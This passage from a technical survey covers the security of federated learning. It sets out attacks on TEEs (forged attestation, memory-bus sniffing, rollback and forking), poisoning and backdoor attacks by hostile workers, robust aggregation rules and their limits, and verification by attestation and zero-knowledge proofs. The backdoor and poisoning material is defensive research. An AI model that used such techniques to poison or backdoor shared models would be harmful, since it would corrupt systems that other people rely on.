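"Full control" is also an overstatement. Owners can refuse to take part, but Eichner and colleagues list the ability to delete data after upload as a possible future improvement. They also suggest that hospitals or banks could process their combined data in a central TEE instead of training separately. That might work very well, but little of the original idea would remain. The new definition is probably closer to what people want from a private system, but using the same name for the old and new definitions makes it easy to miss how much more now depends on the hardware.

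### Flawed chips and trust in their makers

That hardware has had serious flaws. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) showed that an attacker can use software alone to forge attestation reports for the first generation of AMD chips with SEV-SNP. The forged reports can state any version of the chip's internal software, so requiring the latest version doesn't help. If a key service accepted such a report, it would give the decryption keys to a program running outside a TEE. A verifier could refuse reports from that generation of chips, but only after learning of the flaw.

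Another attack, TEE.fail, works on both AMD and Intel systems. According to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys*, the attacker places a device between the processor and its memory, records the traffic, and extracts secret keys.

Asad and colleagues reply that TEEs were never designed to resist physical attacks like this. They assume that the company that owns the machines may run the software maliciously but will not tamper with the hardware. This assumption is reasonable for a bank that rents computers and mainly fears hackers or a dishonest administrator. It is less reassuring for someone who distrusts the company itself, which often controls both the software and the building.

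Eichner and colleagues make the better argument that a breach now requires both a flaw in the hardware and somebody with access to Google's systems who exploits it. In the older arrangement, a dishonest operator was enough. Even so, they say their first version is not fully robust against a malicious data centre operator who can exploit flaws in the processor. They hope to add cryptographic protection that would still work if a TEE failed.

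Even with perfect chips, everyone depends on the manufacturer. Asad and colleagues write that the technology "trades trust in many parties for concentrated trust in one". AMD could build in a back door or lose control of its signing keys, and Google and the phone's owner might not notice.

Relying on more than one manufacturer can reduce this risk. Apple does so in Private Cloud Compute, which isn't federated learning but a service for AI requests too demanding for its phones. According to Help Net Security's *Apple extends Private Cloud Compute to third-party data centers* (2026), Apple is expanding the service to Google's cloud. Any component there that could leak users' data relies on at least two separate sources of trust, from independent vendors, to attest its software. Apple also keeps a permanent record of all the machines involved. Using two vendors helps only if an attacker has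 to defeat both. If a system accepts a report from either one, an attacker needs to find a flaw in only one of them.

### Watching a program from outside

An operator can sometimes learn secrets from a TEE without breaking its encryption, by observing how long the program takes, which parts of memory it uses, or how large its messages are. These are called side channels. They are a particular problem for differential privacy because the noise has to stay secret. If the program releases 8 and the operator works out that the noise was 3, the operator knows that the protected value was 5.

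On some AMD chips, storing the same value in the same place always produces the same encrypted result, so the operator can see whether a value has changed without being able to read it. Newer chips can hide the encrypted memory from the operator's software, but not the timing or pattern of memory use, so programmers have to write code whose behaviour doesn't depend on secret data. Randomising all memory accesses is a more general remedy, but it slows programs considerably. Eichner and colleagues had not added specific defences to their programs and left side channels outside the system's guarantee.

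### Rewinding, copying and starving a program

The operator also controls everything that enters a TEE, including the TEE's own saved data. *DIST-FL* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows that this lets the operator recover individual workers' updates when the TEE combines them without adding noise. Suppose three workers hold 5, 7 and 9, and the program releases the average, 7. The operator restores the program to its state before the calculation, withholds the third worker's update, and gets an average of 6. Multiplying each average by the number of workers gives totals of 21 and 12, so the third worker's value is 9. One rewind per worker is enough to recover everyone's update.

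Withholding updates can also distort the model. In one simulation, Wu and colleagues left out 25 of the 30 workers that held photos of trucks, and the resulting model was poor at recognising trucks. The operator can do this without knowing who has which photos, by rewinding the program, leaving out different workers, and comparing the results.

DIST-FL spreads the server's job over $2f+1$ servers with TEEs, of which up to $f$ may be malicious. The servers keep a common record that prevents any of them from returning to an earlier state. Each server also reports which updates it has received and passes on any that the leading server lacks. The leader can combine the updates only after $f+1$ servers have confirmed, so at least one of those servers is honest. With 50 cloud machines in three data centres and up to 3,400 workers, DIST-FL performed about as well as a single TEE. It needs a majority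 of honest servers, which is hard to establish if one company runs them all.

Wu and colleagues rate a Google design with a similar record as safe from rewinding but vulnerable to biased selection of workers. If the program always adds the full noise, a worker keeps its privacy guarantee whichever other updates the operator withholds. Selective withholding can still bias the model, and differential privacy does not prevent this.

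An operator might copy a program instead of rewinding it, which Takagi and Hasegawa explain is dangerous when the program reuses noise. The program saves its encrypted state so that it can recover from a crash, and the operator starts two copies from the same state. One copy adds Anna's value of 5, zeros from fake workers, and noise of 3, giving 8. The other adds only zeros and the same noise, giving 3. Subtracting the second result from the first reveals Anna's value. If the program never saves its state, the operator can claim that it has crashed and secretly let it continue with fake workers, which reveals more about the earlier noise.

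Google's key service guards against copying by keeping its record on several TEEs that must agree on every change. Takagi and Hasegawa argue that such systems are complicated and may be unable to recover if most of their machines fail at once. They propose using the workers as auditors instead. In each round, the TEE randomly selects the next round's auditors. The next program can combine updates only after enough of these auditors have signed its attestation report. An honest auditor never signs twice for the same point in the record, so if there were two copies of the program, that auditor would sign for only one of them.

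With 10 million workers and 10,000 rounds, 129 auditors per round are enough if 10% of workers are corrupt and 10% drop out. The chance that a copy ever succeeds is then at most one in 100 million, and so is the chance that missing auditors ever stop the training. If a program needs 86 signatures, two copies need 172. Only corrupt auditors will sign for both, so at least 43 of the 129 would have to be corrupt, but on average only 13 are. An auditor downloads about five kilobytes and sends back 64 bytes.

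If only half of the workers are available, all the corrupt ones might be among them, so the system needs more auditors. The method also requires a trusted registry to certify that no more than the assumed share of workers is corrupt. If the operator could fill that registry with fake phones, it would control most of the auditors.

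## What a hostile worker can do, and how far robust averaging limits it

Even if a server can prove which program it runs, its result still depends on the numbers the workers send. If it simply averages them, a single hostile worker can set the result to any value. The usual defence is a robust aggregation rule, whose result a few bad updates can't change much. These rules work well when honest workers send similar updates, but when honest workers differ, no rule can reliably tell a hostile worker from an unusual honest one.

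### Faults, free riders and attackers

A worker can send a bad update without anyone intending harm, because its memory is faulty or its program crashes. In *Approximate Agreement Algorithms for Byzantine Collaborative Learning*, Cambus, Melnyk and colleagues (2025) simulated ten workers with different data. One worker either crashed or sent its gradient with the sign reversed. The model reached more than 78% accuracy in every setting they tried with an aggregation method based on the geometric median (explained below).

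A free rider wants the finished model without doing the work. It might return the model it received, which amounts to reporting a change of zero. If one worker in ten does this, the average change shrinks by about a tenth and training slows a little. The damage is greater if the free rider claims to hold a lot of data.

Poisoning is deliberate and takes two forms. In data poisoning, the attacker puts false examples on a device and lets the normal software train on them. In model poisoning, the attacker breaks into the software and sends made-up updates. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) explains that model poisoning is more powerful because it can send updates that no data could produce. For example, a unit that outputs the larger of its two inputs has a slope of 0 or 1 for each input, so no false example can produce a slope of 50, but a model poisoner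 can report one.

Untargeted poisoning aims to make the model worse for everyone. Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, designed an attack in which the attacker works out which way the model would have moved in each round, then pushes it as far as possible in the opposite direction. On handwritten digits, the attack raised the error rate from 11% to 75%, even though the server used a robust rule called Krum. Data poisoning had limited success against the same kind of server.

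An attacker may prefer to do less damage. Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that if a competitor lowered a model's accuracy from 85% to about 80%, the operator might never find out, because it wouldn't know that 85% was possible.

A backdoor leaves the model working normally except on inputs the attacker has chosen, such as photos of cars with stripes in the background, or any picture with a small letter F added, so ordinary accuracy tests don't reveal it. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested six backdoor attacks in simulations with 100 workers. Ten workers took part in each round, at most 10% of all workers were hostile, and the server used plain averaging.

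When the workers had similar data and reliable connections, several attacks succeeded almost every time. Under more realistic conditions, the results depended heavily on the task. On hospital records, the EdgeCase attack kept working, while three others stayed weak. On shopping records, another attack succeeded with one particular share of hostile workers, but the model's ordinary accuracy also collapsed, which an operator would notice. Several attacks still worked well on photos and text.

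### Why one worker can control an average

Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that no linear rule withstands even one Byzantine worker. A linear rule multiplies each update $V_i$ by a weight and adds up the results:

$$F(V_1,\dots,V_n)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lambda_i V_i,$$

where none of the weights $\lambda_i$ is zero. In a plain average, every weight is $1/n$. In federated averaging, each weight is the worker's share of the data.

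Suppose worker $n$ is hostile and wants the result to be $U$. It sends

$$V_n=\frac{1}{\lambda_n}\Big(U-\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}\lambda_iV_i\Big).$$

When the server multiplies this by $\lambda_n$ and adds the other terms, the honest updates cancel and only $U$ remains. This completes the proof.

For example, suppose three honest workers report 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, which sum to 3. A fourth worker can make the average −10 by sending 4 × (−10) − 3 = −43, since (3 − 43)/4 = −10.

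The formula requires the hostile worker to know the honest reports, but a rough guess is enough to do serious damage. If the honest reports had added up to 3.3 instead of 3, the result would have been about −9.9. In a real model, the worker can do the same for every parameter at once, replacing the shared model with one it prepared in advance. The server could stop this by setting the hostile worker's weight to zero, but only if it knew which worker was hostile.

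### The median, the trimmed mean and Krum

The median of the same four reports is 0.95, halfway between the two middle values, 0.9 and 1.0. It would not change if the hostile worker sent −43,000 instead of −43. For a whole model, the server takes the median of each parameter separately.

The trimmed mean also treats each parameter separately. The server drops the $f$ highest and $f$ lowest values and averages the rest, where $f$ is the number of Byzantine workers it is preparing for. If at most $f$ workers are actually Byzantine, and they make up less than half of all workers, the result always lies within the range of honest values.

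No rule works if half the workers are hostile. Suppose four workers report 1 and four report 10. With no majority, the server can't tell which group is honest. An attacker who can invent enough workers to make up half the total can therefore defeat any of these rules.

The limit also applies to each round separately. If 10% of a very large population is hostile and the server picks ten workers at random each round, at least half of them will be hostile in one or two rounds per thousand. With hundreds of workers per round, this practically never happens.

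Treating every parameter separately ignores how the numbers in an update fit together. The server could instead choose the complete update with the smallest sum of squared distances to the others. Blanchard and colleagues showed that two hostile workers can defeat this rule by cooperating. Suppose five honest workers report 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1. One hostile worker sends −65, which pulls the average far below the honest reports, and the other sends −10, which is exactly the average of all seven reports. The sum of squared distances is smallest at the average, so the server chooses −10.

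Their own rule, Krum, is named after a Bulgarian ruler who fought the Byzantine Empire. The server scores each report by adding up its squared distances to the nearest $n-f-2$ other reports, then chooses the report with the lowest score. With seven workers and $f=2$, it uses the nearest three. Each report of 1.0 scores 0.01, the reports of 0.9 and 1.1 each score 0.03, and −10 scores about 361.

MultiKrum averages several of the reports with the lowest scores instead of choosing only one. The table compares the rules on these seven reports.

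| Rule | What the server does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Average | Adds all seven and divides by seven | −10 |
| Median | Takes the middle value | 1.0 |
| Trimmed mean | Drops the two lowest and two highest | 0.97 |
| Krum | Chooses the report with the lowest score | 1.0 |
| MultiKrum | Averages the five reports with the lowest scores | 1.0 |

Krum's guarantee requires $2f+2<n$, which is slightly stricter than requiring that fewer than half the workers be hostile. It also assumes that the honest workers' updates vary little compared with the size of the true gradient. Krum is slow, too, because the server must compare every pair of updates. With 1,000 workers, that is about 500,000 comparisons, each across the whole model.

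The attack by Fang and colleagues shows that a model can be badly damaged despite a guarantee of this kind. Krum favours reports with close neighbours, and several hostile workers can provide these for each other by sending similar reports. Fang and colleagues add that many proofs describe only how the error shrinks as the data grows. Such a proof would still hold if the error were 100 times as large, a difference that anyone using the model would notice.

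Hostile workers can also send values within the range of honest reports. If the two in the example both sent 0.9, the average would be 0.97 instead of 1.0. A bias this small is hard to notice in one round but can add up over thousands.

### Measuring how robust a rule is

Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, introduced a number for comparing these rules, called the robustness coefficient. Let $F$ be the rule's result, let $S$ be any group of $n-f$ workers that might be the honest ones, and let $\bar x_S$ be the average of their reports. A rule has robustness coefficient $\kappa$ if, for every possible set of reports and every such group,

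$$\lVert F-\bar x_S\rVert^2\;\le\;\kappa\cdot\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}\lVert x_i-\bar x_S\rVert^2.$$

The left side is the squared error, and $\kappa$ multiplies the variance of the honest reports. In the seven-worker example, the trimmed mean differs from the honest average by 0.033, so its squared error is 0.0011. The variance of the five honest reports is 0.004, which gives a ratio of 0.28. $\kappa$ must be at least as large as the highest ratio that any reports could produce.

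A lower coefficient $\kappa$ leads to a better final model. Allouah and colleagues prove that if the variance of the honest workers' gradients never exceeds $G^2$, then after enough rounds the squared length of the average of those gradients is at most about $4\kappa G^2$. This average would be zero at the best model.

If up to $f$ of $n$ workers may be Byzantine, no rule can have a coefficient below $f/(n-2f)$. With 100 workers and $f = 10$, this limit is 10/80, or 0.125. The trimmed mean comes within a constant factor of it when hostile workers are a small minority. The known guarantees for the median and Krum are much weaker, and they hardly improve as $f$ gets smaller. This makes sense because a median can differ from the average even when every worker is honest.

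Allouah and colleagues improve these rules by having the server first replace each report with the average of its $n-f$ nearest reports, including the report itself. In the example, all five honest reports become 1.0, −10 becomes −1.22, and −65 becomes −14.42. The server then applies the median or Krum to these averages.

MultiKrum had no comparable guarantee until 2026, although practitioners had long preferred it to Krum. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, gave the first proof that it is robust. They define $\kappa^*$ as the smallest coefficient that works for a given rule, and prove limits above and below it. For 100 workers and $f=10$, their formulas give these values:

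| Rule | $\kappa^*$ is at least | $\kappa^*$ is at most |
|---|---|---|
| Krum | 1.20 | 6.56 |
| MultiKrum, averaging 90 reports | 0.50 | 2.62 |

MultiKrum therefore has a much better guarantee than Krum in this case, but their ranges overlap, so the bounds don't prove that MultiKrum's true coefficient is lower. The bounds also show that MultiKrum's coefficient is at least four times the theoretical minimum of 0.125.

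### Five ones and two tens

Suppose five workers report 1 and two report 10. The right answer is the average, 3.57, if all seven are honest, and 1 if the two are hostile. The server receives the same seven numbers in both cases, so any fixed rule gives the same answer. Since the two right answers are 2.57 apart, that answer is wrong by at least 1.28 in one of the cases.

More training doesn't help the server tell hostile workers from honest ones with different data. Suppose seven workers are fitting a single parameter $w$, and an honest worker's data give it a loss of either $\tfrac12(w-1)^2$ or $\tfrac12(w-10)^2$. In every round, five workers send the gradient $w-1$ and two send $w-10$. Those two could be honest workers with the second loss or hostile workers imitating them, and the server receives the same gradients either way.

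Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, used this argument to prove a limit for every possible training algorithm. If a share $\delta$ of workers is hostile and the variance of the honest gradients can be as high as $\zeta^2$, there are cases in which the remaining loss is at least proportional to

$$\frac{\delta\zeta^2}{\mu},$$

where $\mu$ measures how sharply the loss curves. The error disappears only if there are no hostile workers or the honest workers agree.

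The same seven reports also illustrate the limit on the robustness coefficient. With $f=2$, the honest workers might be the five that reported 1. Their variance is then zero, so the rule must return exactly 1. But the honest workers might instead be three of those five and the two that reported 10. Their average is then 4.6 and their variance is 19.44, so returning 1 gives a squared error of 12.96. The ratio of squared error to variance is 2/3, which equals $f/(n-2f)$.

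A more realistic measure of how workers differ makes the picture worse. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, let the disagreement grow with the average gradient. If $g_i$ is worker $i$'s gradient and $\bar g$ is the average over the honest workers $H$, they assume that

$$\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{i\in H}\lVert g_i-\bar g\rVert^2\le G^2+B^2\lVert\bar g\rVert^2.$$

Here $G$ covers disagreement that remains even at the best model, and $B$ covers disagreement that grows as the model gets further from it. Allouah and colleagues prove that robust training is possible in general only if

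$$\frac{f}{n}<\frac{1}{2+B^2}.$$

The limit is the familiar one half when $B$ is zero, a third when $B^2=1$, and a tenth when $B^2=8$. Even below the limit, the remaining loss can be at least $fG^2/\big(8\mu(n-(2+B^2)f)\big)$.

The proof again compares two cases that look the same to the server. Two groups of $f$ workers favour different answers, and either group might be hostile. The remaining workers have data that barely favour any answer, so they can't help the server choose between the two. If $B$ is large enough, the two groups can favour answers that are arbitrarily far apart without violating the assumption.

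These are worst cases, and training can go much better in practice. Allouah and colleagues ran tests on a simple prediction task with seven honest workers, each holding a single, different example, and three Byzantine workers. The trimmed mean, combined with the neighbour-averaging step from *Fixing by Mixing*, worked well against four known attacks.

Karimireddy and colleagues also describe a way around their limit. If a model is flexible enough to fit every honest worker's data, all the honest gradients are zero at the best model. The honest gradients then become more alike as training continues, so attackers stand out. A single parameter can't equal both 1 and 10, but a larger model might learn when each answer is right.

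They say this condition typically holds in realistic settings, but that seems doubtful for phones. The first suggestion from Google's early keyboard model was usually wrong, so the model was far from fitting everyone's typing perfectly.

### When the unusual worker is honest

A rule that discards updates from a hostile minority can also discard those from an honest one. Karimireddy and colleagues give the example of workers that hold either −1 or +1 in almost equal numbers. The average is close to zero, but the median and Krum return −1 or +1. The geometric median, which they also consider, has the same problem. It is the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates.

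They then trained digit classifiers with these rules. In one test, all 20 workers were honest, but some digits were much rarer than others, and different workers held different digits. In another, five of 25 workers were hostile and ran a mimic attack, in which they copied one honest worker's updates. The copies are valid updates, so no rule can identify them by their content, but they make that worker's data seem more common than it is.

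| Rule | All honest, some digits rare | Mimic attack | Mimic attack, updates averaged in pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 98.8% | 92.7% | 92.7% |
| Krum | 89.9% | 37.3% | 53.2% |
| Median | 80.4% | 64.3% | 78.6% |
| Geometric median | 82.6% | 78.9% | 91.2% |
| Centred clipping | 98.8% | 91.5% | 92.6% |

The three rules in the middle rows did worse than the plain average in both tests. In the all-honest test, the models trained with them learned only the two or three most common digits. Similarly, a keyboard model trained with such a rule might work well for most people but never learn a minority dialect.

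The last column shows bucketing, the remedy that Karimireddy and colleagues propose. The server averages the updates in small random groups, here pairs, and then applies the robust rule to the group averages. The averages are more alike than single updates, so the rule is less likely to ignore some of the workers. But one hostile worker can spoil a whole group. With 25 workers in pairs, five hostile workers can spoil five of the 13 groups. In groups of three, they could spoil five of nine, which is a majority. Allouah and colleagues criticise bucketing in *Fixing by Mixing* because an unlucky random grouping can remove much of the protection.

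Centred clipping did best overall among the robust rules. The server starts with a guess at the average, limits how far each update can be from that guess, and averages the results. But the server has to choose the limit in advance, and the right value depends on how much the honest workers differ.

Karimireddy and colleagues also have each worker send a running average of its gradients from several rounds, which reduces random variation. That suits a hospital that takes part every week, but a phone that joins once has no earlier gradients to average.

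### How dangerous poisoning is in practice

Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that research has greatly exaggerated the danger from hostile workers. Many papers assume that an attacker controls 20% to 50% of the workers. Google's keyboard had about a billion installations, so 25% would mean 250 million phones. The researchers consider 0.1% of workers a realistic maximum for data poisoning and 0.01% for model poisoning, which requires breaking into each phone. An attacker would have to buy or take over the phones, avoid security software, and keep up with changes to the training program. Someone with that much access could make money more easily by stealing passwords.

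They tested attacks at these levels on 1,000 to 34,000 simulated workers, with plain averaging:

| Task | No attack | Data poisoning, 0.1% of workers | Model poisoning, 0.01% of workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten characters | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| Small colour photos | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Shopping records | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

Training still succeeds here, despite the lemma of Blanchard and colleagues, probably because hostile workers take part so rarely. If 0.01% of workers are hostile and each round has 50 workers, only about one round in 200 includes a hostile worker. Honest workers can repair much of the damage in the rounds between.

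Shejwalkar and colleagues conclude that even plain averaging is highly robust. This seems too generous, because model poisoning lowered accuracy on handwritten characters by ten percentage points, and in the same paper they call a smaller drop, from 85% to between 78% and 82%, significant for a real product.

Their evidence for simple defences is stronger. With robust rules, attacks by 1% of workers lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point in most settings. One of the defences only limits the size of each update, much like the clipping used for differential privacy. In the four-worker example, a limit of 2 would turn −43 into −2, and the average would be 0.25 instead of −10. If the hostile worker were instead averaged with 999 honest workers that all report 1, the result would be 0.997. Limiting how much data each worker can contribute was also highly effective against data poisoning.

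Whether cost deters an attacker depends on the size of the service. Shejwalkar and colleagues estimate that a phone costs about $25. At that price, 0.01% of the phones would cost $2.5 million for a service with a billion phones (100,000 phones), but only $2,500 for a service with a million (100 phones). Breaking into the phones and avoiding detection would add to the cost, but a determined competitor could probably afford to attack a small service. The estimates also assume that the operator keeps out fake workers, which is difficult when workers are anonymous.

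*XFED* (2026) disputes that large-scale attacks are unrealistic. It argues that an attacker could spread malware through a common app or a compromised software update, and that each infected device could then create bad model updates without contacting the others, so the attacker wouldn't have to coordinate thousands of phones in every round. Past malware campaigns make this plausible, but they don't show how many phones in a particular training population an attacker could control. Shejwalkar and colleagues had already considered an insider at an app company who might reach more than 10% of phones, but argued that such a person could probably control the server as well.

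Organisations are a different case. Shejwalkar and colleagues found data poisoning completely ineffective among 50 simulated organisations, even with plain averaging. They also think model poisoning is unlikely there, since banks and hospitals have contracts and professionally maintained software. But Tertulino and colleagues could ruin a model by swapping the labels at two of their ten simulated hospitals. One or two large members can have that much influence in a small group. A contract only helps if the other members can discover who poisoned the model.

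Chen and colleagues' 2026 tests partly support the claim that research exaggerates the danger. Chen and colleagues note that many earlier experiments let hostile workers take part in every round, or in several rounds in a row. If the server picks 10% of workers at random each round, a particular worker has a one in 100,000 chance of taking part in five given rounds. But in the 2026 tests, backdoors still worked on several tasks with at most 10% of workers hostile. Ten percent is far above the levels that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic for phones, though one hostile hospital in a group of ten would reach it.

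Only three of the 14 federated learning platforms that Chen and colleagues reviewed listed a robust rule such as Krum, perhaps partly because such rules can lower accuracy. In a comparison by Shejwalkar and colleagues on small colour photos, Krum lowered accuracy from 86.6% to 46.9% even without an attack, while MultiKrum reached 86.2% and a limit on update size did not reduce accuracy at all. But Chen and colleagues' hostile workers did not enlarge their updates to gain influence, so a size limit might be much less effective against their backdoors than against a report of −43.

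## What a guarantee of correct worker behaviour would have to cover

A robust aggregation rule judges an update by comparing it with the others in the round. A server's operator might prefer each worker to prove that it had done its job, so that the server could accept an unusual update from an honest phone and reject an ordinary-looking one from a cheat. But a worker's job has several parts. Suppose a server sends phones the keyboard model from round 40 and tells each phone to go through its owner's last 400 sentences five times, with a learning rate of 0.1. A worker could fail in five ways:

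1. It isn't a phone at all, but a program on somebody's laptop.
2. It is a real phone, but its owner has replaced the training program with one that sends made-up numbers.
3. It runs the right program, but starts from the model of round 39 or uses a learning rate of 1.
4. It stops after one pass through the sentences to save power.
5. It follows every instruction, but the sentences are nonsense.

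A complete guarantee would have to establish five claims: the device is genuine, the prescribed program ran, it used the right model and settings, it did all the required work, and the data are true. Engineers have several ways to establish the middle three claims, which concern computation, but these slow training by anything from a few percent to a factor of a thousand, and establishing that the data are true is a different kind of problem.

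### Checking the device before it trains

Google's 2019 system used Android's remote attestation to check phones without identifying their owners. Bonawitz and colleagues claimed only that this gave some protection against poisoning by compromised phones.

Microsoft's federated learning platform, described in *Project Florida* (Madrigal Diaz, Manoel and colleagues, 2023), makes a similar check. Before joining a task, a device must present a certificate covering its hardware, software and configuration, which a trusted third party verifies. The platform has built-in support for two such verification services, Google's Play Integrity and Huawei's SysIntegrity. Its software also runs on laptops, but neither service is meant for them.

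A check like this is good evidence that the device is genuine, if the third party is competent and honest. It is also indirect evidence about the program, because a genuine app on an unmodified phone normally runs the code its developer shipped. But the check happens before training, so if malware takes control of the app afterwards, the server still holds a valid certificate. The certificate also doesn't record which model the phone trained or how many passes it made.

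### Recording the training as it happens

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Trustworthy Federated Learning via Remote Attestation for Mitigating Byzantine Threats*, designed a system called Sentinel that watches the training itself:

1. The developer adds code to the training program that reports every jump, function call and return, and every use of certain important variables.
2. At the start of a round, the server sends the worker the model and a fresh random number, called a challenge.
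3. The worker trains in the ordinary part of its processor. A recorder inside the processor's TEE logs the path the program takes and what happens to the variables. The learning rate, the batch size and the loaded data are read-only from the start.
4. The device signs the log, the update and the challenge with a key kept in the TEE.
5. The server compares the log with the path the program should have taken. It also checks, for example, that only the proper training step changed the weights. If something doesn't fit, it discards the update.

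The challenge prevents a worker from resubmitting an earlier valid report. Because the signature covers the update, the worker also can't change the update after training.

Only the recorder runs in the TEE, so the system adds fairly little overhead. On a Raspberry Pi, a small single-board computer, Sentinel made training 8.7% to 20% slower and used less than 1% more memory. Training an image classifier on 256 small photos took 18.2 seconds instead of 15.2. The server needed at most about six milliseconds to check a report.

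Zhang and colleagues then tested Sentinel on 100 simulated workers, some of them hostile. Backdoor attacks succeeded up to 99.9% of the time when the server used Krum, and never when it used Sentinel. This result is limited because every attack either diverted the program to a malicious training step or replaced the honest update with another, which are the two things the recorder is designed to catch. A worker that trained correctly on data that had been false from the start would have passed.

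Sentinel also requires the server to trust the added code, the privileged software that protects the device's memory, the TEE and the hardware, all of which are on the worker's device. Zhang and colleagues considered military devices that a distant enemy breaks into through software flaws, and they don't claim to stop physical attacks. In their setting, the owner of the devices and the operator of the server are on the same side. But a phone's owner may be the attacker, and can take the phone apart or try to replace its privileged software.

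### Linking the records of a whole training job

*VerifiableFL* (Guo, Vaswani and colleagues, 2024) records the server's work as well as the workers'. Each step of the job runs in its own protected environment, which produces a signed record containing fingerprints of the step's inputs, code and output. When a hospital does its training, for instance, the record contains fingerprints of the model it received, its dataset, the training program and the resulting update.

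An auditor can then join the records into a chain. The fingerprint of the model that the server produced must match the fingerprint of the model that each hospital trained. The fingerprints will not match if a hospital changes its update before sending it, and a link will be missing if the hospital skips the step that adds noise for privacy. The same test exposes a server that omits one hospital's update from the average or sends different models to different hospitals. VerifiableFL is therefore one of the few designs that give the server and the hospitals evidence about each other.

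Guo and colleagues call the protected environment an exclave. It protects the program but does not hide data. An ordinary TEE tries to do both, and its attestation often depends on a key in memory that software can reach. If a side channel leaks that key, an attacker can forge reports. In an exclave, only a separate security processor holds the signing key, so someone who could read all of the exclave's memory still couldn't forge a record.

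Guo and colleagues tested the system with up to four workers on cloud machines. It slowed training by less than 10% for five models, including BERT and GPT-2, and by 29% for a very small image classifier that took little time to train. A filter for harmful text added 257 seconds per worker, about 2% of GPT-2's training time. The auditor could confirm, without seeing a dataset, that the filter had processed it.

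The prototype emulated part of the exclave in software, because AMD doesn't let outsiders change the firmware of its security processor. The design still depends on genuine reports from the chip. Shen and Qin forged such reports for the first AMD chips with SEV-SNP, which are of the same generation as the prototype's processors.

A record proves only that at least one run of the program turned these inputs into this output. A hospital could therefore run the training ten times, with the examples in a different random order each time, and submit whichever update suited it best. The server could prevent this by fixing the random choices in advance.

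### Proving the arithmetic

A zero-knowledge proof can establish the claims about computation without any special hardware in the worker's device. Take a model with one parameter that predicts $p=wx$. The server sends $w=0.3$ and a learning rate of 0.1, and the worker holds a single example, $x=2$ with the correct answer $y=1$. One step of training consists of four equations:

$$p=wx,\qquad e=p-y,\qquad g=ex,\qquad w'=w-0.1\,g.$$

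The prediction is 0.6, the error is −0.4 and the gradient is −0.8, so the new parameter is 0.38. The worker first publishes a commitment to its example, a fingerprint that fixes the data without revealing them. It then proves that it knows an $x$ and a $y$ that match the fingerprint and satisfy all four equations. The server learns that 0.38 is the correct result of one step on the committed data. The proof itself reveals nothing more about the data, though the update still can.

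A real training step has the same three phases on a far larger scale. The forward pass makes the predictions, the backward pass calculates the gradients, and the update changes the parameters. *VeriLoRA* (2025) proves the correctness of all three phases for LoRA, a method that freezes a language model's original weights and trains only small added matrices.

*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) compares the overhead of such systems. Proving a step with VeriLoRA takes about a thousand times as long as performing it. Proof systems calculate with whole numbers of 31 to 256 bits, whereas AI chips are built for 8-bit and 16-bit numbers. The proof also has to account for every intermediate value. For one step of a 7-billion-parameter model, these values take up about 2.9 terabytes of graphics memory in total, so the program has to work through the model one layer at a time.

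The systems below prove different things on different machines, so their times are only roughly comparable. The figure for Kaizen, an earlier system, comes from *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026). The figures for *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) are for text of 2,048 tokens.

| System | What it proves | Model | Time to make the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen | One full training step | VGG-11, an image classifier | About 15 minutes |
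| VeriLoRA | One LoRA step | 3 to 13 billion parameters | 122 to 249 seconds |
| *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* | One step on a small added part | Size not reported | 17 to 31 seconds |
| VeriDP | Clipping and noise in private training | Up to 11.2 million parameters | 0.34 to 8.5 seconds per example |

Checking a proof is much quicker than producing one. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, a laptop verified the final proof for a whole training run in 0.18 seconds. A server could therefore check thousands of workers, but the workers would struggle to produce the proofs. With VeriLoRA running on a data-centre graphics processor, a worker that took 300 steps in a round, as in one of McMahan and colleagues' digit experiments, would need 10 to 21 hours to prove its work. A keyboard model is thousands of times smaller, but a phone is also much slower than that processor, and none of these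 measurements come from phones.

These proofs also can't show that the device is genuine. Someone with a powerful computer could invent 50 workers and produce a valid proof for each, perhaps using the same data every time.

### Proving the result instead

Some systems avoid this overhead by proving how well the finished model performs. In zkLLMPoT, the trainer commits to a model before an auditor chooses the test text, so the trainer can't tailor the model to it. The trainer then proves the committed model's loss on that text. The overhead doesn't depend on how long training took. Proving the main operations of a model with 13 billion parameters takes 131 seconds.

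*Zero-Knowledge Proof-Based Consensus for Blockchain-Secured Federated Learning* (2025) applies the idea to workers. Each worker commits to its trained model, receives a test set from the organisation that wants the model, and proves the model's accuracy on that set.

Good accuracy is weak evidence of correct behaviour. If a free rider returned the model it had just received with a few digits changed, that model would score about as well as everyone else's, and so would a model with a backdoor. An honest worker with unusual data might do badly on a test set made for typical users. Accuracy tests can screen out useless updates, but they don't establish any of the five claims.

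### Proof-of-learning and its refutations

Before these proofs were practical at all, researchers tried a method that needed much less computation. *Proof-of-Learning* (2021) proposed that whoever trains a model should save copies of it along the way, called checkpoints, together with the data used between them. A verifier reruns the training between a few of the checkpoints and compares the results with the saved copies. The method was originally meant to settle who had trained a model. A thief would have only the final version, and researchers hoped that inventing a believable history for it would take as much computation as training it.

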